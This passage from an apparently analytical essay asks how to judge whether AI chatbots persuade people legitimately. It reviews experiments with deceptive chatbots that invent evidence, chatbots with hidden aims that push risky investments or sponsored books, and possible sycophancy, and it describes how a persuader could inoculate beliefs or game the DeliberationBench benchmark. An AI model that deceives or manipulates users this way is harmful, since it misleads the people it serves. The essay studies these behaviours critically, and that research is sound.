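The correcting AI supplied new facts as it rebutted the old claims. For example, it told the participant worried about chemicals that the lines behind aircraft are condensation trails. Learning that an AI had to invent its evidence is also a reason to doubt the theory, because a capable AI would presumably have used real evidence if there were any. Both are sound reasons to believe the theory less. But people may also have resented being fooled, or noticed which answer the researchers would now consider sensible, having just confirmed that they had probably heard falsehoods. Participants were exposed to all of these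 influences together, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed. Giving a random half of participants the notice without the second conversation would begin to separate them.

The starting rating is also a misleading baseline. Ending below it sounds as though the false claims left no trace, but the people who heard only the case against a theory ended much lower still:

- in the first experiment, 12.1 points below their starting level, compared with 5.8 for people who heard the false case and then the correction
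- in the second, 12.9 points below, compared with 3.2

These gaps of six and ten points are what one would expect if some of the false persuasion had survived, though the comparison is rough because the correcting AI had a narrower task than the debunking AI. To test this, researchers would need a group that had a neutral chat before hearing the same facts as the corrected group.

The larger problem is that the correction was itself a conversation with a persuasive AI, so how much of a belief survives depends on the relative strength of the two persuaders. If the first moves people up by 14 points and the second moves them down by 19, they end five points below where they started, and the result would be the same if the first had told the truth and the second had lied. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a small study with 83 participants,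 59% of the people who talked with a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. Ruth might well give up her accurate belief after talking with a chatbot that always disagreed with her.

The timing also limits what the corrections can show about later approval. They came minutes after the persuasion, before anyone had repeated the theory to a friend or looked for more evidence. Participants then gave their last rating. A belief held for two months might be harder to dislodge, or the correction's effect might fade faster than the lie's.

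### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Older experiments give some reason to expect that a discredited claim will keep some influence on belief. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates to do an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from invented ones. They told each student that she had done well or badly, then revealed that they had chosen her score at random beforehand and that it did not reflect her ability. Students still tended to think they were good or bad at the task, in line with the false score. In the second experiment, other students who had watched the procedure, including the debrief, also kept their mistaken impressions.

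The debrief worked better when the researchers also explained how first impressions can persist after the evidence for them is gone. Most students who heard this explanation gave up their false views of themselves. Telling people only that a claim is false may therefore be a weaker test than also warning them that they will be tempted to keep believing it.

People probably hold on to such beliefs partly because they have found reasons of their own. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters, and asked some of them to explain why this might be so. Both are easy to explain, since a bold firefighter may save people whom a cautious one wouldn't reach, or may get colleagues killed. The researchers then revealed that the case studies were fictitious. People's beliefs about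 firefighters persisted anyway, and the results suggested that inventing an explanation had helped them persist. Daniel may likewise have worked out why drivers in the imaginary town would have had fewer crashes, and his explanation would still seem sensible after he learned that the town wasn't real.

Someone who learns that the example behind his new belief was made up could still reasonably keep some of that belief, because a plausible mechanism is some evidence, though weak. But some of what remains may be only a leftover impression.

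Psychologists have studied the leftover impression as the continued influence effect. In the standard task, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert used in 1994, people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentions carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one says there weren't any. Many people still mention the liquids when asked what could have caused the explosions. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect* recounts that this happens even among people who remember the correction, and even after a warning that misinformation tends to persist.

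Unlike the conspiracy experiments, these experiments include a baseline group that never hears the false report. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, corrections typically reduce people's reliance on misinformation, but often not to that group's level. Attitudes can show the same pattern as factual inferences.

How much of a false claim's effect remains after a correction can depend on the kind of claim. In one experiment in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections undid the effect of false claims that were positive, but only part of the effect of those that were negative. The corrections removed about the same amount in each case, but the negative claims had moved attitudes further to begin with. A rule that judged persuasion by what survives a correction would therefore treat the negative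 claims as better founded, although both kinds were false.

### The advantage of speaking last

In the conspiracy experiments, the correction always came second, and the order matters. In a 2010 study, Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave people competing messages about political issues, such as the Patriot Act, a US surveillance law, either together or some time apart. Opposing messages of similar strength tended to cancel out when people received them together, but when time passed between them, the later one usually had more influence because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

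Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) connect this with wider research on news and election campaigns that also finds an advantage for the most recent message. This advantage complicates a delayed test. Suppose researchers wait a month after Daniel's conversation and then present the case against 20 mph limits. Much of the original effect will have gone, as the follow-ups of political persuasion found, and the new case will be fresh in his mind. He will probably move against the limits whether or not his chatbot was honest. If the researchers waited another month before taking the final rating, some of the new case's advantage might disappear.

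Chong and Druckman also found an exception among people who evaluated information carefully as it arrived. These people had more stable attitudes and gave more weight to the messages they had heard first. So whether a belief survives can depend on when people hear the opposing argument and how they process information, neither of which has much to do with whether the belief is true.

### Making a belief resistant

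A persuader can also prepare people for counterarguments. William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961, comparing weak arguments with the weakened germs in a vaccine. He worked with beliefs that Americans rarely heard anyone dispute, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Participants first saw a few mild objections along with replies to them. Their beliefs later held up better against a stronger attack than those of people who had read only supporting arguments. John Banas and Stephen Rains found in a 2010 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, that inoculation works in a range of settings. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes their further finding that the resistance extends to objections the inoculation didn't mention.

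The method doesn't require the belief to be true. Daniel's chatbot could have told him that motoring groups would deny the trial happened, and that the council had taken the results off its website after complaints from drivers. When the researchers later explained that there was no trial, he would already have heard that people would say so. Many conspiracy theories include this defence by explaining in advance why the authorities would deny them. A persuader can therefore manipulate a measure of whether beliefs survive, so the measure fails a basic requirement for a reference point. If developers selected chatbots for producing beliefs that survive counterarguments, they would probably get chatbots that inoculate users against those counterarguments.

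Recent work on inoculation mostly tries to make people better at spotting manipulation in general. Researchers hope this leaves people just as willing to believe what is true, but the evidence is mixed. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reanalysis of educational games which found that players became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. However, a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people found that inoculation improved judgement without making people generally distrustful.

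Guo and colleagues ran their own experiment with 749 Americans. Some learned about 13 groups of persuasion techniques that are common in misinformation, and were reminded that using such a technique doesn't make a claim false. Participants then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who had been briefed weren't significantly better overall at distinguishing true claims from false ones than those who hadn't, but they did better on unfamiliar topics, where the gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.42 points wider. Encouragingly, average belief in the true claims was almost identical in every group, at 5.08 or 5.09. However, participants were judging single written claims, without a chatbot to answer their objections.

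### What people do when they learn the persuader's aim

In several 2026 experiments, researchers told people what a chatbot was trying to do. These experiments are useful here because disclosure seems like the mildest possible challenge to a changed belief. It adds no arguments about an issue such as speed limits, so it shouldn't overpower the belief the way a second persuader might.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. People who received no disclosure moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's side. Those who saw a prominent label identifying it as AI moved about as far (13.1 points), probably because almost everyone already knew. A third group saw the same label before and during the conversation, and also read the chatbot's instructions beforehand, including one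 to hide its aim. They moved only 6.3 points. They also thought the conversation more manipulative and the campaign's methods less acceptable, although all three groups talked to the same chatbot.

A general warning can reduce persuasion about as much as a more specific one. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand told people before the conversation that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings reduced the change in attitude by 48%. Also telling people which side the AI would take made no significant difference. The warnings didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general, which suggests that they had not simply decided to disbelieve everything a chatbot told them.

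Disclosure removed half of a chatbot's usual effect, but this doesn't show that half of the effect was illegitimate, because none of the chatbots in these two studies was known to be honest or dishonest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, so the disclosure probably weakened some accurate arguments along with any bad ones. Orchinik and Rand assigned some people to a chatbot that used facts and others to one that used emotional appeals, and found that the warning's effect did not differ significantly between them. They leave its effect on accurate or socially beneficial persuasion for future work. Ruth might discount her casualty figures after learning that her chatbot had an agenda, even though the figures are correct.

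Discounting one-sided evidence a little would be reasonable, since it deserves less weight than balanced evidence. Researchers need a disclosure that makes Daniel discount the evidence much more than Ruth does, and only an experiment that includes both kinds of chatbot can show whether a disclosure has that effect.

Warnings during the conversation can have larger effects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) studied 488 people who asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as pushing them towards risky investments. For about half of them, an interface flagged manipulative replies from the third one onwards, and named the tactic and the hidden incentive for anyone who clicked. People shown the flags moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 for the others. The flags were unusually good because they came from the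 chatbot's own plan for each reply. When the researchers used another model to detect the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely matched those of human readers.

At the end, Smith and colleagues revealed the hidden aim to everyone and asked them to rate the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of five questions they fell further among people who hadn't seen the flags. Those people still rated the advice higher than people who had seen the flags all along, so learning about the manipulation afterwards did not fully make up for not knowing during the conversation. If this holds more widely, people who learn about manipulation later will tend to judge the advice more leniently than they would have if they had known at the time.

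People can resist manipulation without recognising it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared training before a conversation with warnings during it, among 150 people who were planning a trip and researching a work presentation. Only simple warnings during the conversation significantly reduced how often people followed the AI's slanted recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Warnings that required a written response did not significantly help. In every group, most people flagged none of the manipulative replies when they had the chance, and the simple warnings did not make people noticeably better at flagging them.

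Disclosure has had less effect on shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were secretly sponsored. Of the people using an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot that promoted those books. Telling people about the sponsorship beforehand and labelling the sponsored books reduced the chatbot figure only to 55.5%, which was not a significant drop.

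Salvi and colleagues also used disclosure after the event. Participants chose whether to keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, then chose again after learning which books the chatbot had been promoting. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. The researchers conclude that people largely stood by their choices. But only 30% to 39% had kept the book before the disclosure, so the drop is equivalent to about one in seven of them changing their minds. Participants also couldn't exchange the book for another one, so those who kept it valued it at more than a dollar but may still have wished that the chatbot had shown them something else. And the share fell by 3.2 points even where the chatbot had put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, so some people seem to have objected to the sponsorship itself.

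The table sets out when people learned about the persuasion in each experiment, and what is known about accurate persuasion.

| Study | When people learned | Main effect | Effect on accurate persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Before judging written claims | Better judgement of unfamiliar claims, no clear gain overall | Belief in true claims unchanged |
| Orchinik and Rand | Before | Attitude change down 48% | Not tested |
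| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Before and during | Attitude change down from 12.6 to 6.3 points | Probably weakened, since the chatbot had instructions to use facts |
| Smith and colleagues | During, then after | Belief change down from 15.3 to 3.3 points; advice rated lower after the full disclosure | Not tested, since every chatbot had a harmful aim |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Before or during | Simple warnings during the conversation cut compliance from 71.7% to 53.7% | Unknown |
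| Salvi and colleagues | Before and during, or after | No significant effect on choice beforehand; about 5 points fewer kept the book afterwards | Unknown, but fewer people kept books even after neutral descriptions |
| Costello and colleagues | After, with a rebuttal | Belief down 19.2 points in the first experiment | Debunking survived the correction in the fourth |

### A balanced test

To test whether changed beliefs that survive a challenge are more likely to be true, researchers would have to set equally strong opponents against true and false claims. The simplest experiment would use factual claims with known answers. Some participants would hear an honest case for a true claim, and others would hear a deceptive case for a false one. Every participant would also talk with an opponent of the claim, and researchers would randomize whether the case or the opponent came first.

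| Group | First conversation | Second conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest case for a true claim | Opponent of that claim |
| 2 | Opponent of that claim | Honest case for a true claim |
| 3 | Deceptive case for a false claim | Opponent of that claim |
| 4 | Opponent of that claim | Deceptive case for a false claim |

Further groups would have a neutral chat in place of one conversation, to show what each persuader and each opponent achieves alone.

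Both orders are necessary because of the advantage of speaking last. Suppose that people start at 40, the persuader adds 10 points, the opponent takes off 8, and whoever speaks last gains 3 more:

persuader first: 40 + 10 − 8 − 3 = 39

opponent first: 40 + 10 − 8 + 3 = 45

A study that used only the first order would find that the belief had fallen below its starting level, while one that used only the second would find that half of the change remained. Averaging the two results, which gives 42, removes the effect of order if that effect is the same size in both directions.

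The researchers would then compare how far the opponent reduced belief in the true claims and in the false ones. They should choose cases in which the honest and deceptive persuaders had similar effects at first, so that neither set of claims has further to fall. If opponents reduce belief in the false claims by 8 points and in the true ones by 3, surviving the challenge is some evidence that a belief is true. If they reduce both by 8 points, survival is evidence only of the persuader's skill.

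It is less obvious what would make two opponents equally strong. They could use the same model, with the same limits on time and length, but researchers would still have to decide whether the opponents may lie. Results from Costello and colleagues suggest that this decision would largely determine the outcome. When GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it was about equally persuasive for and against conspiracy theories. When it had to be accurate, it lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them and raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for them. Honest opponents should therefore weaken false beliefs more than true ones, as the test requires, though they would still weaken true ones somewhat by paltering, or misleading people with true statements.

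Some evidence suggests that hearing two sides argue helps people get factual questions right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after either watching two AIs argue opposite sides or consulting a single AI adviser. Their judgements were more accurate after the debates. Among people sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with an adviser, but the difference between the two methods was not significant.

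Using honest opponents means that somebody has to check the facts first, but participants' ratings still add information about what each belief depended on. A fact-check can establish that the trial in Daniel's conversation was fictitious, but not whether it persuaded him, since he might have been thinking mainly about his daughter's walk to school. If his rating drops sharply when he learns the truth about the trial, his belief probably depended heavily on the lie. This is close to Williams's test of whether a belief survives an understanding of its origin, except that researchers can compare Daniel's group with people who never heard the lie.

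The design is harder to use on questions of value. If the dispute is about how much longer journeys should take to keep a street quiet, researchers can't sort participants into those who heard the true case and those who heard the false one. Researchers could still give both sides equally able advocates and see which view participants end up holding.

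## Deliberative polls as the standard of comparison

In a deliberative poll, ordinary people hear able advocates for both sides and then report their opinions. If a random sample of the public favours 20 mph limits more after such a poll, that is some reason to approve of a chatbot that moves people the same way. *DeliberationBench* makes this comparison for 65 policy proposals. It relies on how opinions changed among people who never used Daniel's chatbot, rather than on Daniel's own verdict on his change of mind.

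### From the random sample to the second survey

The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in the 1980s, and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls. Organisers draw a random sample of people and ask their opinions on a list of proposals before they see any briefing material. An advisory committee whose members disagree vets a document that gives the case for and against each proposal. The participants then meet in one place, usually for a long weekend, and organisers assign them at random to small groups. Trained moderators make sure each group covers both sides, and keep their own views to themselves. The groups agree on questions to put to panels of competing experts. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again.

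Participants answer in confidence, and nobody asks them to vote or reach agreement. Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without attending.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) defends the opinions people form in deliberative polls partly by pointing to incentives. One vote among millions almost never decides the outcome, so most people have little reason to study tax policy. In a group of 13, their opinion plainly matters, and they may have to explain it. The psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded in 1990 that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgements.

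In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) describe the goal as a person's "full-consideration" attitude, the one they would hold with unlimited information and thought. Nobody can observe it, but weighing balanced arguments should bring people closer to it. This resembles the hypothetical reflection that Christman and Williams had in mind, except that participants in a deliberative poll do some of the reflecting.

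*DeliberationBench* also makes a political argument for using deliberative polls as the standard. People who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to consider it. They could then accept such polls as a standard for AI without first agreeing on which way a chatbot should move people's views.

Critics want more evidence that deliberative polls improve participants' opinions. openDemocracy's *The problems of deliberative polls*, part of a debate that followed criticisms by Professor Lupia, complained that the organisers of one European poll had left this claim implicit when they could have turned it into testable hypotheses. The complaint is fair, because although participants often know more about the subject afterwards, there are no correct answers against which to judge their opinions on a question such as a wealth tax.

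### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a poll called America in One Room, and 523 of them completed it. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and rated each from 0 to 10. A control group of 844 people took essentially the same surveys at home. Some of the changes in ratings were very large.

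| Proposal | Democrats in favour, before and after | Republicans in favour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 89%, 95% | 36%, 61% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 66%, 88% | 23%, 62% |
| Give every newborn a government bond that grows until age 18 | 62%, 21% | 15%, 5% |

The control group's opinions barely changed. The two parties had started out sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. Their average positions moved closer on 22 of these, and on 20 the narrowing was significant compared with the control group, counting one where both parties ended up on the same side. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a 0-to-100 scale, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 14 points more than in the control group, and Republicans' ratings of Democrats by 15.

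Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again in July 2020, during a bitter presidential campaign. They combined answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' averages.

| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
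| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Overall | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About 29% of the shift on immigration and 16% of the shift on foreign policy remained. For comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of their AI's effect on political attitudes remained after a similar time. A third of the overall shift remained, but even that seems to disappear when compared with changes in the control group.

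Fishkin and colleagues don't think a deliberative poll is undermined if its effects fade. They wanted to know what the public thinks when the issues are fresh and people have engaged with the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it must give up the idea that legitimate persuasion has to last, and must accept that a person's earlier verdict can deserve more weight than a later one. A weekend of balanced discussion would fail a test of lasting effects about as badly as a chatbot does.

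Some effects of deliberation did seem to last. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely, had more confidence in their own opinions, and were better at naming the parties that controlled the House and Senate.

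However, the groups differed somewhat from the start. The participants were more educated and slightly more liberal, with about 3 points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans. These differences probably don't explain everything. Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to predict votes from people's initial characteristics, and participants near the middle of the policy scale still favoured Biden more than predicted. The weekend's opinion changes were the main route to a Biden vote that the researchers could identify, but they raised its probability by only about two percentage points.

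### Setting a chatbot beside four polls

*DeliberationBench* draws its proposals from four polls. The counts below follow the paper's full list of questions.

| Poll | US participants | Subjects used | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room (2019) | 523 | Taxes and benefits | 9 |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy (2021) | 962 | Emissions and energy sources | 12 |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform (2022) | 582 | Voting rules | 8 |
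| Meta Community Forum (2023) | 393 | How AI chatbots should behave | 36 |

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

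The models were not told to persuade, and their only instruction for the policy discussions was not to reveal their name or maker. Participants were told to use the chatbot as a discussion partner to explore their own views. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of participants said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. A typical rating moved up or down by 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals, although some of that movement is ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings.

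The researchers then calculated each proposal's average change in the original poll and its average change after people talked with an AI. If AI conversations influence people as deliberation does, the proposals that gained the most support in the polls should also tend to gain the most after the conversations, and they did. The association was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The p-values don't measure how strong the association is, only that one at least this strong would turn up by chance about once or twice in a hundred studies if the two sets of changes were unrelated.

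### What a positive association leaves open

An invented example shows what this kind of comparison can miss. Each figure is an average change on the 0–10 scale.

| Proposal | Deliberative poll | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| More night buses | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| More cycle lanes | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| A congestion charge | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| More speed cameras | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

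Both chatbots have a correlation of almost exactly 1 with the poll, because the changes in support they produce follow the same order as the poll's, with similar spacing. But Chatbot B increases support for every proposal, including the two that lost support in the poll. A correlation doesn't measure the overall size of the changes or any shift that applies equally to every proposal. *DeliberationBench* describes the models' influence as "directionally aligned" with deliberation, but the correlation alone can't establish that. Readers also need to look at the individual changes, which the paper plots.

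The averages also don't show how each person came to change their mind. If a poll had raised support for 20 mph limits, Daniel's made-up trial would improve his chatbot's score as much as Ruth's real figures would improve hers. A chatbot could lie constantly and still score well if its lies moved opinion in the same direction as the polls had.

*DeliberationBench* tested models as they normally behave, without a deliberately deceptive one for comparison, so it doesn't include a known-groups test. Researchers could add one fairly easily by telling honest and deceptive chatbots to argue for randomly chosen sides. If deliberation follows the evidence, the honest chatbots should be more persuasive when they argue for the side that poll participants moved towards, while the deceptive ones should do about equally well on either side. Costello and colleagues found roughly this pattern with conspiracy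 theories, where a fact-checker could supply the right answers. Finding it again with policy proposals would be good evidence that the polls can stand in for the fact-checker.

A positive association might also arise because the polls and the chatbots share something other than good reasons. If briefing documents and chatbots both lean towards the opinions of university-educated experts, they will move people in similar directions whether or not the experts are right.

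The control group rules out two other explanations. More than half of the proposals are about chatbots, so using one for ten minutes might change people's answers. Ratings also usually drift towards the middle the second time people give them, which could make the two sets of changes look alike. If either explained the result, the association should also have appeared in the control group, who talked about travel, but there it wasn't significant for the political proposals (p = 0.46) or the chatbot ones (p = 0.26).

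This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks. Each topic had about 255 people who discussed it and only 85 in the control group, so chance errors in the control group's averages would be about 1.7 times as large. A modest association there could easily have gone unnoticed. The more convincing test is whether the association is significantly stronger in one group than in the other.

### How noise weakens the comparison

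Both sets of averages come from limited samples, so each contains chance errors. These errors make the association look weaker than it really is. If they are independent of each other, the relationship is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of poll changes × reliability of AI changes)

Reliability here is the share of the differences between proposals that is real rather than due to chance. If the true correlation is 0.8, and the reliabilities are 0.6 for the polls and 0.5 for the AI experiment, the observed correlation would be about 0.44. Even if the chatbot's influence matched deliberation perfectly, the expected correlation would be only 0.55.

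*DeliberationBench* therefore notes that its estimates probably understate the true association. For the same reason, a middling score is hard to interpret. It could come from a chatbot that follows the polls closely but was measured with a small sample, or from one that follows them loosely and was measured with a large sample. More conversations would make the chatbot measurements more precise, but the errors in the polls can't be reduced because the polls are over.

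The 65 proposals also provide less information than 65 separate tests, because they fall into 12 topics and the same people rated every proposal within a topic. For example, three of the proposals are about ranked-choice voting in local, state and congressional elections, and someone who comes to like it for one will probably like it for all three.

The researchers found no clear overall differences in how the six models changed people's views. One topic, emissions targets, produced a significant difference (p = 0.01), but with 12 topics there is about an 11% chance of at least one result like that by luck. Each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so noise could have hidden a model's unusual slant on one subject. The finding is therefore better evidence against large differences than against small ones.

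People did notice differences between the conversations. They rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 significantly lower ratings on most of these qualities. As in the persuasion experiments, how much people liked a conversation poorly predicted its effect on their opinions.

### Closer on average, but not closer together

Disagreement fell in the polls but not after the AI conversations. Across the benchmark's proposals, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls. After the AI conversations, it changed by +0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The overall spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations.

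The rise is uncertain, because it wasn't significantly larger than the control group's (p = 0.07). The finding that Democrats and Republicans didn't move closer together is more credible, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis.

The same change in average opinion can leave people closer together or further apart. If everyone moves up by one point, the average rises by one and people remain as far apart as before. If half of them move up by three and the other half move down by one, the average still rises by one, but the two halves may end up further apart.

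*DeliberationBench* suggests that the chatbots may have been sycophantic, though the paper doesn't test this. It may also matter that people in a deliberative poll have to answer questions from someone who disagrees with them, while people talking to a chatbot can choose what to ask. Neither explanation fits perfectly with the paper's finding that the changes still correlated with the polls among people of each party and among people with different starting opinions. This shouldn't have happened if the chatbots had merely agreed with everyone.

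Whether the difference counts against the chatbots depends on why deliberation has authority. If it has authority because people take their opponents' reasons seriously, a smaller gap between the parties may be a sign that they did, and a benchmark that compares only averages misses it. But agreement isn't valuable in itself, and two groups can also move closer because both heard the same misleading argument.

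### Groups that conform or go to extremes

Sunstein has long argued that discussion can make opinions worse. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* describes group polarization, the tendency of a group to move further in the direction it already leaned. If most members favour gun control, they will mostly hear arguments for it, and some will adjust their views to fit in. Sunstein (2000) also quotes a warning that as a consensus forms, people become reluctant to mention information that contradicts it.

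Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll removes the conditions for this. Random assignment mixes the groups, the briefing document supplies arguments that participants might not have raised themselves, and confidential answers give them less reason to conform. The evidence mostly supports this reply. Luskin and colleagues, who include Fishkin, examined 2,601 combinations of group and issue from 21 polls. They found no strong or regular tendency for groups to become uniform, go to extremes or adopt the views of their more privileged members. If anything, groups became slightly more uniform and slightly more moderate.

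The Dallas results are more mixed than this average suggests. On the 0–10 policy score, where 5 is neutral, participants leaned left on immigration at the start (4.34) and much further left at the end (3.17). By Sunstein's definition, the sample polarized on that issue, even though its Democrats and Republicans moved closer together. An imbalance in the discussion might have caused the shift, or one side might have had better arguments. On the economy, the same people leaned left at the start but moved right, so they weren't just moving further in the direction they already leaned.

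### The disputed cause of the change

In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) looked for evidence that good arguments change people's minds in these polls. He studied Europolis, a three-day poll on immigration and climate change held near Brussels in 2009, with 348 participants from across the European Union and a control group of 729. Two months later, participants were more favourable to immigration than the control group by 0.38 points out of 10, after adjustment for their starting views and characteristics.

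Sanders tested five explanations for participants' changes of opinion: the kind of people who attend, gains in knowledge, the quality of the group discussions, pressure to conform, and the influence of experts, politicians and briefing papers. None was satisfactory, and different factors seemed to matter for different people and subjects. The measures were indirect, since Sanders often had to rely on participants' ratings of how useful each part of the event was. People are often poor at identifying what changed their minds, so these measures could miss a real effect of argument, and the results don't prove that reasons had no influence.

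More than half of the increase in support for action on climate change came before the discussions began, which is awkward for the standard. Support for such action, even at some cost to the economy, rose from 5.87 at recruitment to 6.29 on arrival and 6.65 by the end. Participants may have read the briefing papers or followed the news more closely because they knew they would be discussing the issue. That is still a kind of deliberation, but it isn't the careful exchange of reasons that gives the method its prestige.

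Participants also became more favourable to the European Union, which wasn't one of the two subjects for debate. Three pleasant days in a hotel with people from all over Europe could have caused this without any argument. But an earlier EU-wide poll didn't produce this shift, so it may depend on the subjects discussed.

Other studies give discussion and argument a larger role. In *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) randomly varied the order in which people in and around New Haven, Connecticut, discussed two local issues, and surveyed them between the two discussions. Formal discussion had a sizeable effect on views about sharing tax revenue between towns, a subject few had thought about, but only a slight effect on views about the much-debated expansion of an airport. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the association between argument quality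 and the outcome of deliberation depended on how quality was measured, and suggests that people selectively take up well-reasoned arguments.

Which account is right matters a great deal if the polls are used as a benchmark. If people in the polls changed their minds because of the arguments, a chatbot that produces similar changes might be giving people similar reasons. We can infer much less about the chatbot if they changed their minds because of the people they were with, or because they had agreed to spend a weekend on politics.

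### Briefing papers, old polls and better-informed chatbots

Organisers choose what goes into the briefing document and which proposals people discuss. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views can catch obvious bias, but *DeliberationBench* concedes that nobody can make these choices from a neutral "view from nowhere". The choice of proposals can determine the overall result. In Dallas, people moved right on the economy and left on other issues, so a poll with more economic proposals would have found a smaller shift to the left, or a shift to the right.

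The benchmark's selection is lopsided, since 36 of its 65 proposals come from a forum on chatbots that Stanford ran with Meta, which makes one of the six models. Developers have a direct interest in some of these questions, such as whether a chatbot may use someone's past conversations without telling them. *DeliberationBench* recommends being especially suspicious when a model departs from the polls in a way that benefits its maker. It would be sensible to treat the forum's briefing materials with the same suspicion.

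All the participants were American, and the ideal of free discussion between equals comes from Western liberal democracy. The paper acknowledges that people in other traditions might not consider this process the right way to judge influence.

Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of their remaining questions to need new polls soon. The benchmark therefore lacks the subject that produced the largest shifts of the five in Dallas. New polls are expensive, but using an old one could mean penalising a chatbot for knowing about recent events.

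*DeliberationBench* proposes examining large disagreements between a chatbot and the poll one at a time, because the chatbot might sometimes do better, for instance by correcting an error in the briefing document. This is a good policy, but it means the poll no longer settles the hardest cases. Someone has to read the conversations, check the claims and decide who had the better reasons. The polls are then most useful for finding the proposals worth examining this closely.

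The same policy should apply to agreement, since a chatbot can move people in the same direction as the polls by bad means. The researchers advise against training models to match the polls. Because the results are public, a developer could raise a model's score by teaching it which proposals gained support and having it nudge users accordingly, without anyone deliberating.

### Someone else's considered opinion

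This standard avoids several problems with asking people for their own verdicts. A chatbot can't gain approval by flattering or otherwise influencing participants in a poll that took place before it existed. Nobody has to remember an old rating or work out which argument was persuasive. Once the polls exist, researchers can score a new model as soon as the conversations end, without waiting months for participants who may not come back.

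However, the standard can't be used to judge what happened to a particular person. A delivery driver whose income depends on journey times may have excellent reasons to turn against 20 mph limits while the average participant in a poll comes to favour them. And Daniel's opinion can change in the same direction as the poll's while he still objects to being lied to. His objection isn't counted because nobody asks him, and the participants whose considered opinions are used never agreed to speak for him.

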